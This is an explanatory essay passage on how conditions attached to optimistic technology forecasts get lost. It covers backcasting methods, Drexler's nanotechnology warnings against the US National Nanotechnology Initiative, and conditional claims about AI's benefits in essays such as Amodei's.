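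According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin thinks the plan relies on uncertain premises, including that developers can align a very powerful system and that the leader can keep control during a race. If several companies followed the plan, each might see the others as the threat. In the formula for a good outcome, Buterin is disputing P(good | C), the probability of a good outcome if a careful company stays in front.

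He would rather distribute defensive AI tools widely, and he suggests dividing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) among several countries so that no single organisation holds them all. He also sympathises with companies that publish their weights for anyone to use. Publishing weights would spread power, but nobody can recall them afterwards, so it counts as defence only if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

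## How does backcasting keep conditions in view?

Buterin left readers of his 2042 pandemic story to work out most of its social conditions. Backcasting means working backwards from a desired future and writing such conditions down, often with a date for each. Energy analysts developed it in the 1970s and 1980s as an alternative to forecasts that extended current trends.

### Lovins's two energy paths

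In *Energy Strategy* (1976), Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, compared two paths the United States could take over the next fifty years. The "hard" path continued existing policy. Americans were using about 75 quadrillion BTU of energy a year, and most official projections for 2000 were between 130 and 170 quadrillion. The country would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000 under such projections.

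Lovins planned the "soft" path backwards from its goal, an economy that ran almost entirely on renewable energy in 2025. He asked what people would have to do to get there, and when. They would have to double their energy efficiency by shortly after 2000. They would need renewable energy well under way before the worst of the decline in oil and gas, and cleaner ways of burning coal to fill the gap. Governments would have to reform more than 3,000 conflicting and often obsolete building codes, and stop subsidising energy. Householders would need a way to borrow for solar heating as cheaply as a utility borrows for a power station.

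Some of Lovins's conditions come out of a calculation. He wanted vehicles to run on fuels such as alcohol, made from farm, forestry and urban waste. American breweries and wineries produced 5% as many gallons as the oil industry did of gasoline, so a fuel industry 10 to 14 times their size would produce 50–70% as many. Since a gallon of gasoline holds 1.5 to 2 times as much energy as a gallon of alcohol, this would replace about a third of the gasoline. The claim that America could run all its transport on waste therefore depends on vehicles becoming three times as efficient. Otherwise, the fuel industry would have to be 30 to 42 times the size of the breweries and wineries.

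Because Lovins wrote down his conditions, people can see that the one on demand held, at least roughly, and the one on supply failed. RMI, the institute he co-founded, reported in 2012 that the United States was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of energy productivity, close to the soft path. Energy productivity is economic output per unit of energy, so it also rises when an economy moves from steel to software, even if no building or machine becomes more efficient. RMI added that the United States still relied on fossil fuels, and the country still got most of its energy from them in 2025.

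### From experts to participants

John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He turned Lovins's idea into six steps, centred on a model of the future economy that the analyst uses to work out how much energy people would need. According to Quist's doctoral thesis on the method and its effects, *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, and never meant the results as blueprints. In *Futures under glass* (1990), Robinson extended the method to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. He also pointed out that people can work backwards from a future they want to avoid.

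In Quist's summary, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in his 1996 paper *Essence of Backcasting* that the method suits complex, persistent problems that need major change, especially where current trends are part of the problem and markets ignore some of the costs. The time horizon also has to be long enough for radical alternatives to develop. Dreborg thought that people's sense of what is reasonable could prevent change, so a study should describe futures they would otherwise dismiss.

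Experts carried out most of the early backcasting studies. From 1993 to 2001, the Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme also involved companies, research institutes, public bodies and interest groups, because they had knowledge and money that the plans would need. Philip Vergragt helped design the programme's approach, and Jaco Quist joined in 1994 to work on alternatives to meat. Vergragt and a colleague wrote that "future visions alone are not enough" without a plan for the present.

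In the Dutch textbook chapter *Backcasting*, Quist sorts research on the future by whether it concerns likely, possible or desirable futures. Forecasters study the likely ones. If current trends are the problem, an accurate forecast shows them continuing, which gives little help to someone who wants to break them. Höjer and Mattsson, two Swedish researchers whom Quist discusses, combine forecasting with backcasting. They begin with forecasts, turn to backcasting only if the desired future looks out of reach on present trends, and then use forecasting models to check the path to that future.

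A worldbuilder can also start from a desirable future, and the Future of Life Institute's contest required a timeline. But entrants didn't have to show that the events on it would be enough to produce their world. Showing this is the main task of a backcasting study. In practice, the difference can be smaller. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) note in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that some studies may only sketch a path forwards from the present "with the end-point in mind".

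### The steps

Practitioners divide the work differently. Robinson has six steps, the Dutch programme had seven, and a version for companies called The Natural Step has four. The common procedure is roughly this:

1. Set criteria for the desired future, and a date. The Dutch programme wanted people to meet their needs with a twentieth of the environmental burden within 40 to 50 years. Twenty is the right factor if, for example, the population doubles, each person consumes five times as much, and the total burden still has to halve (2 × 5 × 2). The organisers treated the number partly as a metaphor for a very large improvement.
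2. Describe the present, including who controls the system and how energy and materials move through it. Separate what the participants can change from what they can't, such as world population.
3. Build the future in enough detail for someone to check it against the criteria.
4. Work backwards. For each feature of the future, ask what has to be in place before it. TU Delft (2007), in slides for a lecture on the method, has students ask which cultural, structural and technological changes are necessary, who is needed, and what should be done.
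5. Test whether the path is feasible. Check that there is enough land, money and time, and find out who would object. If the path fails, change it or change the future.

Working backwards also produces deadlines. If steps lasting d₁, d₂ and so on have to follow one another, and the last must end in year T, people have to start no later than

$$t_{\text{start}} = T - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n)$$

Lovins thought a whole country could convert its cities to district heating, which pipes hot water to buildings from a shared source, in 30 to 40 years. To finish by 2025, it would have had to begin between 1985 and 1995. If politicians needed five years to pass the law, they would have had to take it up between 1980 and 1990. The condition that cities convert to district heating leaves a government free to wait unless it includes a start date, such as 1985.

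Backcasting also has shorter versions for ordinary policy work. Guidance from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) describes a workshop in which participants brainstorm the changes needed to reach a desired future, test and refine them, choose a path, and draw up an action plan with key decisions on a timeline. Wilson and colleagues say this last step is often weak because a vision set decades ahead gives policymakers little guidance on what to do now. They suggest treating this step as an ordinary decision, by stating the objectives, listing the policies that might serve them, and comparing the trade-offs.

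### Replacing Dutch meat

One of the first Dutch projects concerned meat. Livestock farming in the Netherlands caused serious pollution, mainly from manure, and used a lot of land for feed. The organisers hoped to replace some meat with "Novel Protein Foods" made from plants or microbes. In 1993 the consultancy Arthur D. Little identified fifteen broad categories of protein and processing technology. From 1994 to 1996, food technologists, economists, consumer researchers and environmental scientists drew eighteen options from these categories and then narrowed them to seven, using pork as the benchmark.

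They also defined an end point in which foods with a twentieth of pork's environmental burden would replace 40% of the meat eaten in the Netherlands by 2035. The target for 2005 was 5%. The researchers first thought of these foods as substitutes for a piece of meat, but came to see them as ingredients for foods such as sausages, pizzas and soup.

The project's agenda listed seven groups of activities. The right-hand column below spells out the condition behind each.

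| Activity on the agenda | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Inform the public | People know what the foods are and trust them |
| Train professionals and pass on knowledge | Food companies employ people who can make them |
| Study consumers and develop marketing | People choose them over meat |
| Do basic research and organise supply chains | Someone can extract the proteins and supply them in bulk |
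| Develop products and ingredients | The foods are good enough to eat regularly |
| Improve crop growing and environmental measurement | The burden really is far lower than that of pork |
| Change regulation and adopt social measures | Government helps the new industry grow and the meat industry shrink |

Some of these conditions are much harder to meet than others. A laboratory with enough money can do basic research, but only a government can meet the condition in the last row. Livestock was also an important industry with powerful allies. Some people at the Ministry of Agriculture and on the national agricultural research council had opposed the project from the start, and one group wanted to make livestock farming more profitable instead. The council accepted the topic only after long discussions, and after the organisers changed its name from "alternative protein sources" to the more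 neutral-sounding "Novel Protein Foods".

A little arithmetic shows which conditions matter most. Let s be the share of meat that people replace, and let the new food have 1/k of the burden of meat. If people eat the same amount in total, and other meat is about as harmful as pork, the total burden falls by

$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With s = 0.4 and k = 20, it falls by 38%. The researchers put k between 10 and 30 for their seven options, which gives a fall of 36% to 39%. Tripling k, the environmental advantage of the food, hardly changes the fall, while doubling the number of people who switch would double it. The programme's factor of twenty would require a fall of 95%. The project could therefore meet that criterion for each product and still miss it by a wide margin for the Dutch diet as a whole.

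### What followed

Earlier researchers had evaluated backcasting projects soon after they ended or, in one case, three years later. In *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist returned after seven to ten years to three Dutch projects on novel proteins, household nutrition and rural land use.

The protein project's largest successor was the research programme Profetas, which ran from 1999 to 2004. It involved nearly 50 people and cost around three million guilders, or about €1.4 million. The earlier project had concluded that introducing the foods on a large scale would be feasible, given more research. Profetas treated feasibility as an open question and asked whether a partial move from animal to plant protein would be technologically possible, more sustainable and socially desirable. It dropped the microbes and concentrated on one crop, the green pea.

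Five companies helped to fund Profetas, and three left before it ended because of takeovers or changes in strategy unrelated to the research. One of them, Boekos, was a major maker of vegetarian food until a meat company bought it and closed that side of the business. DSM, another of the five, went on developing an ingredient made from mould, largely with government money. A project at Wageningen University switched from food for people to feed for fish and calves, on the grounds that it is hard to get consumers to accept meat alternatives. The 38% depends mostly on consumers accepting them.

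So the project did affect what people researched, but this is much weaker evidence that the Netherlands was on course to replace 40% of its meat. Quist is careful about cause and effect, and doesn't credit the project with related research at a national food institute. But he had worked on the project and helped write its agenda, so he wasn't an outside judge.

His account also suggests that somebody must keep promoting the idea, a condition missing from the agenda. The chair of the Dutch backcasting programme belonged to the small group of scientists whose discussions led to Profetas. Hans Linsen, a former director of Unilever Research who had managed the protein project, then chaired the committee that ran Profetas. Without them, the same seven activities might never have been carried out.

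Quist reports considerable differences between backcasting projects in how much follow-up they had after five to ten years. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting: From vision to niche* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) returns to the food and land-use projects. A niche in this literature is a protected setting where people try out a technology away from normal market pressures, so reaching one can be a real achievement and still leave the technology far from 40% of the market. On his *Research Profile* page, Quist lists things to look for in such evaluations, including whether the vision has spread, whether networks have formed and whether institutions have adopted the vision, though all of these can happen without the end point coming any closer.

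### What the list leaves open

Whoever chooses the future to work back from also shapes the list of conditions, and Robinson's procedure doesn't specify who sets the criteria. In the protein project, stakeholders at the workshops wanted to discuss other options, but the organisers had already fixed the aims. Environmentalists at the time tended to ask people just to eat less meat, which doesn't require a new food industry.

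The seven conditions therefore belong to one route. A step is necessary for the outcome only if every workable route includes it, and a single backcast can't establish that. Several backcasts from the same end point would help, since a step that appears in all of them is more likely to be necessary.

Participants can also make the route too easy, much as Kokotajlo feared that contest entrants would set takeoff speed to "easy mode". The feasibility test should rule out an assumption that breaks the laws of physics, but it may not rule out one that is merely lucky, such as a cheap solution to the hardest technical problem. Participants can guard against this by testing the path under less favourable circumstances. Kok (2011) analysed workshops on the future of Europe's fresh waters that combined backcasting with exploratory scenarios, which describe several possible futures whether or not anyone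 wants them. This combination lets a group check whether its plan for clean rivers would still work in a much drier climate or a stagnant economy.

A complete list of conditions doesn't give the probability that they will all hold. Wilson and colleagues compare backcasting with formal decision analysis and write that uncertainties "underpin the approach" but are "not addressed" by it. If all seven conditions in the protein project were necessary and independent, each would need about a 91% chance of holding to give the plan even odds. A feasibility test can show that Dutch politicians could shrink the meat industry, but it can't show whether they would do so.

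People may also repeat the vision of the future without the steps needed to reach it. The TU Delft slides state the protein project's vision as "40% of the meat will be replaced by Novel Protein Foods" and give the year as 2040, although Quist's thesis from the same year has 2035. The slide calls this a "future vision" and immediately lists the changes it requires, so students at the lecture could hardly have missed the condition. But anyone who copied only that line would have an unconditional forecast. A single slide doesn't show how often people do this.

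### Backcasting for AI

In February 2025, the Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute launched a free online course that teaches backcasting and worldbuilding. Learners write scenarios for 2035 that cover AI's effects on technology, government, the economy and everyday life. The Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, a podcast episode about the course, lists guest lecturers including the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie and the historian Ada Palmer.

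Ten years is a short horizon for backcasting. Robinson proposed 20 to 100 years and the Dutch programme used 40 to 50, partly to give slow changes time to happen. With only ten years, many of the necessary steps must already be under way, and working backwards should show this quickly.

Suppose a learner imagines that a vaccine designed by AGI has nearly ended malaria by 2035. If testing the vaccine takes five years and distributing it takes three (both figures are invented), researchers need the vaccine by 2027, and developers need an AGI they can trust by the same date. The condition "if developers solve alignment" has become "if developers solve alignment by 2027", which is much more demanding. If the learner replies that AI will make the trials faster, then faster trials, and regulators who accept them, become conditions too.

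The exercise works only if learners keep the list with the story. The podcast page invites them to "share your optimistic vision for 2035", and someone could do that by submitting only the finished world. Foresight's AI Pathways project goes further by also asking forecasters about its milestones.

In August 2025 the Future of Life Institute published *Tomorrow's AI*, a website with thirteen interactive scenarios in which advanced AI changes the world "for better or worse". The bad scenarios could be starting points for the other kind of backcast that Robinson described. A group could take a future in which a few people control the most powerful AI systems, work back through the events that led there, and look for one that somebody could prevent. Blocking one necessary step is enough to close off a route to a bad future, whereas people have to complete every necessary step to reach a good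 future by a given route. But there may be many routes to a bad future, and the group has to think of them all.

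## What happened to the warnings when nanotechnology became a government programme?

In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imagined self-copying machines overrunning the earth and asked how people could prepare to prevent it. He thought the same machines could make everyone rich if people prepared well. When the US government announced a large programme for "nanotechnology", the word he had made popular, in 2000, hardly anyone in government was discussing how to prepare for the danger he had described.

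### What assemblers were meant to do

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler complained that even computer chip makers still handled atoms "in unruly herds". He proposed building machines smaller than a cell, called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. Living cells contain similar machines, called ribosomes, which build proteins by following instructions copied from DNA. Drexler took them as proof that people could program molecular machines.

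A single assembler would be far too slow to make anything large, so assemblers would first make copies of themselves. If each takes 1,000 seconds to build another, then after t seconds one assembler has become

$$N = 2^{t/1000}$$

assemblers. After ten hours there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

Drexler's main example is a rocket engine that grows in a vat. An operator lowers in a base plate carrying a "seed", a tiny computer with the plans, and pumps fill the vat with a milky fluid full of assemblers. Some stick to the seed, receive their positions in the plan from it, and catch others, until they form a scaffold in the shape of the engine. The pumps then replace the fluid with fuel and raw materials, and the assemblers build the engine from diamond fibre and sapphire. The process takes less than a day and hardly any labour, and the engine has over 90% less mass than a metal one.

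He ends the chapter by saying that assemblers "will be able to make virtually anything from common materials without labor". He doesn't give the conditions for this until seven chapters later.

The danger comes from the same doubling. Drexler continued the calculation until the copies outweighed the earth, though he added that in a bottle of chemicals they would run out of material long before then. Outside the bottle, they might not run out so soon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quotes his warning that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than solar cells could crowd out real ones and fill the world with inedible foliage. People came to call such a disaster "gray goo". Drexler also worried about deliberate use. A state with assemblers could conquer or exterminate its rivals, and he thought a country that fell even a day behind might not survive.

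### What the benefits depended on

Drexler expected a dangerous period no matter how careful people were, because a destructive replicator is much easier to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Most of his safeguards were meant to get people through that period.

The first developers would keep replicators behind several walls, or in space. They would design the replicators to stop after a fixed number of copies, to need an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, and to break down rather than evolve when their instructions changed. The public would get "limited assemblers", which could make houses or toothbrushes but nobody could reprogram to make weapons or more assemblers.

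Scientists would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler designed a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb. Sensors, a diamond shell and an explosive charge surround a working space no wider than a human hair. If anyone breaks in, the charge destroys everything inside. Only information can leave. After a public safety review, a design tested in the laboratory could go into limited assemblers for everyone to use.

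He called these delaying tactics. For permanent protection, he wanted "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators as white blood cells destroy germs. Engineers would develop the shields by testing them against threats inside the sealed laboratories. AI systems could contribute the equivalent of a million years of engineering, because they would work a million times faster than human engineers.

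Drexler's evidence that shields are possible is that immune systems, police forces and armies often succeed. This evidence is encouraging but not very strong, since the animals alive today descend from those whose defences worked. His plan also requires AI systems that people can trust, and a lead over everyone else. He expected a "leading force", probably controlled by one or more democratic governments, to have an overwhelming military advantage for a while and use it well. Buterin wants defences that work without anyone trusting the people in charge, and he would count such a military advantage as one of the dangers.

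Drexler considered a worldwide ban on nanotechnology and rejected it. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps, so there is no obvious place to stop, and inspectors couldn't find a laboratory's microscopic replicators. He did want activists to press to delay particular dangerous work until the defences were ready.

Drexler's optimism was conditional in Romer's sense. He wrote that it would be rash to predict a rosy future but that the problems didn't seem insurmountable. He thought the greatest danger was probably laziness, and that nobody could say whether enough people would make enough effort.

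Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to help "prepare society for anticipated advanced technologies" (Baum, 2003, in *Nanotechnology*). The institute, which now runs the Existential Hope programme, continued to develop the safeguards. Its *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book, divides nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products, and proposes letting the public have only the approved products.

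### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) subtitled it "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". The budget would raise federal spending on the field from $270 million to $497 million in a year. (A fuller White House fact sheet (2000) corrected a $2 million error, making the total $495 million.) The request set aside $28 million, about 6%, for "ethical, legal, and social implications" and workforce programmes together, so research on the implications would get only part of that.

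In the prepared text of his *Remarks on Science and Technology Investments*, Clinton (2000) invited the audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find a tumour of only a few cells. He added that some of the goals "may take 20 or more years to achieve". But a week later, in his State of the Union address, he told Congress that "soon researchers will bring us" the strong materials.

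Other official statements were more careful. The White House (2000) announced that nanotechnology "could revolutionize the 21st century", just as the transistor and the Internet had led to the Information Age. Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, told Congress in a letter that July, quoted by SpaceNews, that he expected a profound impact on the economy and society, "perhaps comparable" to that of information technology or molecular biology. Lane later recalled that nanotechnology was "a good story" that a politician could take home to constituents.

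In the Caltech speech, Clinton also warned that insurers could use genetic information to refuse people cover, that someone could clone a human being, and that computers could track everything people do online. He described what the government was doing about each danger. But he mentioned no dangers from nanotechnology, neither the kind Drexler had warned about nor more ordinary ones, such as workers inhaling very small particles.

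The programme grew quickly. By February 2003, Government Executive's *Think Tiny, Think Big* (2003) was describing a $700 million effort across 16 agencies.

Supporters of the programme often quoted a forecast, published by the National Science Foundation in 2001, that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year by about 2015. Whether the forecast came true depends on what one counts. The consultancy Lux Research put sales of "nano-enabled" products above $1 trillion for 2014, but it counted the whole price of each product. Under this method, a $30,000 car containing $30 worth of nanotube-strengthened plastic adds $30,000 to the total. Estimates that count only nanomaterials and similar components are far lower. None of these products came from an assembler, so neither kind of estimate measures progress towards what Drexler promised.

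### Joy's warning

In April 2000, three months after Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He took seriously the dangers Drexler had described, but not the remedies Drexler proposed. He feared that an active shield might itself attack living things, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

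In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) replied that Joy was right to worry about self-replicating technologies, but that most technological prophets had tunnel vision, which made the threats look too large and the possible solutions too small. They thought that society shapes a technology as it develops and so has more chances to respond than the prophets see.

A warning can lose its conditions, as a promise can. Drexler had said that replicators would be dangerous unless people prepared, and had spent two chapters on how to prepare, but much of that was missing from the popular idea of gray goo. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel prize for discovering a form of carbon, saw the result in 2003, when he read the best 30 of hundreds of essays that Houston schoolchildren had written before he came to speak. Nearly half the writers assumed that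 self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those children were deeply worried about them. The essays were on "Why I Am a Nanogeek" and he read only the best, so they don't show what most children believed.

### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley had become interested in nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991, and he became a leading supporter of a national programme. He also came to think that assemblers were impossible and that talk of their dangers threatened public support for real research. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he gave two reasons why assemblers couldn't work. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom near the site, which would take more "fingers" than there is room for (the fat fingers problem). Some atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of going where they should (the sticky fingers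 problem).

Drexler answered in an open letter, which appeared with three further letters in Baum's article in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. He said he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to one another.

Smalley accepted that a machine with something like an enzyme at the end of its arm could do precise chemistry. But he objected that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium. A water-based assembler therefore couldn't build a radio or a laser, he argued. If Drexler had a chemistry as precise as an enzyme's that worked without water, Smalley said, it had "eluded us for centuries".

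Drexler replied that he was describing a factory, not a cell. Computers would control it, conveyors would carry the molecules, and mechanical arms would bring them together without any liquid. The arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. The factory would also be very fast, because a part shrunk to a millionth of its size and moving at the same speed has a millionth of the distance to travel, so it can repeat its movement a million times as often.

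Smalley was not persuaded. He compared chemistry to love, which nobody can produce by pushing a boy and a girl together. Two molecules that meet will usually react, but usually in the wrong way. For the right reaction to happen, the surrounding atoms have to guide them along a particular path, and he thought this required something very like an enzyme, in a liquid. Drexler had said that engineers could avoid bad reactions by choosing different conditions or a different product, but Smalley expected the reactions that worked to make up "a very, very short list".

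This matters because building a part takes many steps. If a part takes 1,000 reactions and each succeeds 99% of the time, only about one part in 23,000 will be perfect, whereas 99.9% will be perfect if each reaction fails once in a million times. Drexler's factory needs a failure rate close to one in a million, though he also planned spare parts to make up for faulty ones.

Smalley was wrong to treat water as essential, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler says he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse the claim about water. Foresight also counted Smalley's remark about enzymes as a concession.

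But an assembler might not work even if one of Smalley's arguments fails. His point about the short list remains, and only experiments can answer it. Drexler offered calculations, which he said had survived a decade of scrutiny, but nobody has yet built his factory.

The exchange was about whether assemblers were possible, so safeguards hardly came up. Drexler wrote of dangers of "first-rank importance" and called for an independent scientific review, but he didn't mention limited assemblers, sealed laboratories or active shields. He wanted the United States to develop the technology first, arguing that the danger made vigorous research by the country and its allies more urgent and that failing to develop it would amount to "unilateral disarmament". His letters said very little about what the country should do once it had the technology.

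Drexler had also changed his design. The factory would sit on a desk and contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", which made it much less likely to destroy the biosphere. But he said it could build more factories, so people could still multiply it quickly and use it to make weapons. Smalley closed by telling Drexler that he and people around him had "scared our children" with a monster that would never exist.

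### The 2003 Act

The exchange appeared too late to influence Congress. The Senate had already passed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 18 November and the House had passed it on 20 November. President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December.

The U.S. Congress authorised five agencies to spend a combined $810 million or so for 2005, rising to about $1.02 billion for 2008, or $3.68 billion over the four years. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress still has to provide the money each year. These sums exclude the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health.

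The Act also contains many provisions on risk. Congress told the programme to set up research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". It also required research centres to work on those concerns, called for public discussions such as citizens' panels, and created a centre to study nanotechnology's effects on society and recommend ways to prevent problems.

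Two further studies bear directly on Drexler. In one, Congress asked whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing. The term usually means that molecules come together by themselves, and in 1986 Drexler was already describing viruses that did so in a test tube. People disputed whether a machine could assemble molecules under mechanical control, but Congress didn't ask that in those words. In the other study, Congress asked whether responsible development needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The topics included self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defensive technologies.

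The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeats the Act's instructions to the committee that carried out the review. In its 2006 report, the committee considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become. It favoured experiments to find out, which was a more cautious answer than either Drexler's or Smalley's.

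The table compares Drexler's case with the programme as the White House and Congress set it out between 2000 and 2003.

| Drexler's case | The federal programme |
|---|---|
| Machines that build almost anything | Not among the stated goals |
| Abundance with hardly any labour | Stronger materials, denser memory, earlier diagnosis, a new industrial revolution |
| Runaway replicators | A topic for one study |
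| Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers | Nothing |
| Active shields | "Defensive technologies", a topic in the same study |
| Open institutions with checks on their power | Outside reviews, an advisory panel, public discussions |

Federal law addressed the dangers Drexler had warned about, but it didn't make development conditional on resolving them. He wanted people to have safeguards in place before they released the technology. Congress funded research on the risks alongside research on the technology, and nothing in those provisions made any of the work wait for the risk findings. Such research can still do a great deal of good, since it may reveal a danger in time for a regulator to act. But a programme can continue for years even if its risk research is unfinished or has found nothing reassuring.

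### Two readings

On one reading, officials retained Drexler's promise of molecular manufacturing but dropped his warnings about it. The New Atlantis argued for the first half of this reading in 2004. It said that business groups had modest aims, but that lawmakers discussing the industrial potential of nanotechnology thought they were investing in Drexler's molecular manufacturing, not in stain-resistant trousers. If so, they should have worried about its dangers too.

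The official language supports this reading up to a point. Clinton defined nanotechnology as the ability to manipulate matter "at the atomic and molecular level" and spoke of arranging atoms one by one, which sounds very much like an assembler. But he was quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, who had discussed the idea at Caltech in 1959. The sugar cube seems to come from the same lecture. The day after Clinton's speech, Wetterau (2000) pointed out in *Re*, a message to a mailing list, that the White House was borrowing it from Feynman. So officials could have taken their most Drexler-like phrases from Feynman rather than Drexler.

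On the other reading, officials rejected the technology that the warnings were about, funded a different field under the same name, and then paid for safety and social research suited to that field. Drexler's complaint supports the claim that they rejected the technology. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reported his fear that national policy, by rejecting the original goals of nanotechnology, was hampering discussion and increasing security risks. The later policy debate also fits this reading. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* lists environmental, health and safety concerns next to the difficulty of manufacturing nanomaterials on a commercial scale, which are reasonable concerns about the materials that companies were actually making.

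One way to decide between the readings is to check whether officials promised anything that only assemblers could deliver. Someone who thinks assemblers are impossible can fairly ignore gray goo, but must also give up promises such as the rocket engine in the vat. The White House's main examples did not need assemblers. Carbon nanotubes, which Smalley studied, looked like a way to make materials stronger than steel, and neither denser memory nor earlier cancer detection requires self-copying machines. The slogan about an industrial revolution is harder to judge because it could describe either technology.

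The second reading therefore fits the budgets and the Act better, while the first may well describe what some politicians believed. Both could be true because the word "nanotechnology" covered both kinds of work. A senator could vote for it with Drexler's factories in mind, and a chemist could spend the money on nanotubes, without either saying anything false.

Officials were less justified in ignoring Drexler if they only thought he was probably wrong. Even a 5% chance of machines that could kill everyone would justify some preparation. The study Congress ordered was a sensible response to such doubt, but it came after four years of rising budgets.

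Drexler's later accounts put some of the blame on how people had read him, and a little on the book. In a conversation recorded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), he said that *Engines of Creation* had used a less conservative standard of proof than his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, and discussed a wider range of possibilities. He had used the term "universal assembler" in a section heading, but said he had never meant that it could make literally anything. Open Philanthropy also found a caveat in *Engines of Creation* that nanotechnology "will not be able to build everything that could exist", though caveats spread less easily than headings.

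He didn't withdraw the warning. *The stealth threat*, a later interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, still introduced him as an expert on both the benefits and the dangers of new technology.

There has been no plague of replicators, but this doesn't show that Drexler's safeguards were unnecessary, because he proposed them for assemblers, which nobody has built. For the same reason, the case can't show how a government would treat conditions on a technology it believed in and was about to deploy.

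In the same speech, Clinton gave warnings about genetics and information technology but none about nanotechnology, so the omission also doesn't show that officials generally leave warnings out. Two possible explanations fit the speech. Voters may already have known about cloned sheep and online tracking, while a danger from nanotechnology would have been news to most of them and made the programme harder to sell. Or his advisers may simply not have believed in the danger.

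## How do conditional claims about AI's benefits lose their conditions in public argument?

The government's nanotechnology may have been a different technology from Drexler's, so officials could leave out his warnings without changing their own claims. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, have each written a hopeful essay about AI that contains conditions. The AI case is easier to check because anyone can compare the essays' wording with the headlines and summaries that followed.

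### Four ways to lose a condition

| Move | Conditional claim | What it turns into |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting the "then" without the "if" | If developers solve alignment, AI will end most infectious disease. | AI will end most infectious disease. |
| Turning "could" into "will" | AI could double crop yields. | AI will double crop yields. |
| Treating a necessary condition as sufficient | AI will benefit everyone only if it is cheap. | Once AI is cheap, it will benefit everyone. |
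| Motte and bailey | AI could end poverty if governments share the gains. | AI will end poverty (except when a critic is listening). |

When people drop the "if" from a claim about AI's benefits, they present the chance of a good outcome under one condition as the overall chance, and when they change "could" to "will", they present a possibility as a near-certainty.

Mistaking a necessary condition for a sufficient one turns an upper limit on the chance of a benefit into a lower limit. For example, if everyone can benefit from AI only if it becomes cheap, and it has a 60% chance of becoming cheap, then the chance that everyone benefits is at most 60%. Someone who thinks cheap AI is enough for everyone to benefit would conclude that the chance is at least 60%.

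The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte and bailey" in 2005. In a medieval castle, the bailey was a courtyard that was pleasant to live in but hard to defend, and the motte was a mound with a tower where people retreated from attackers. The advocate in the table makes the bold claim (the bailey), retreats to the conditional one (the motte) when somebody objects, and returns to the bold one when the critic has left. An advocate who keeps to the conditional claim after retreating has only corrected a mistake. A single essay can't prove that its author is doing this, because the proof depends on what the author says after being challenged.

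### "Machines of Loving Grace"

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, tries to describe "what a world with powerful AI might look like if everything goes right". By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. He assumes for the sake of the essay that it arrives reasonably soon, and he mostly sets misalignment aside. He writes that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and that if the AI is unaligned, "we're back to talking about risks".

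He is much surer of some benefits than of others.

| Area | What he hopes for within 5–10 years of powerful AI | How he qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50–100 years' worth of progress | Experiments and clinical trials still take time |
| Mental health | Cures or prevention for most mental illness | "My guess" |
| Poverty | Growth of 20% a year in the developing world | "A dream scenario, not what happens by default" |
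| Democracy | Democracies lead the world, and more countries become free | "Not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" |
| Work | People live well even if the economy no longer needs their labour | No clear answer, and people will probably have to fight for a good one |

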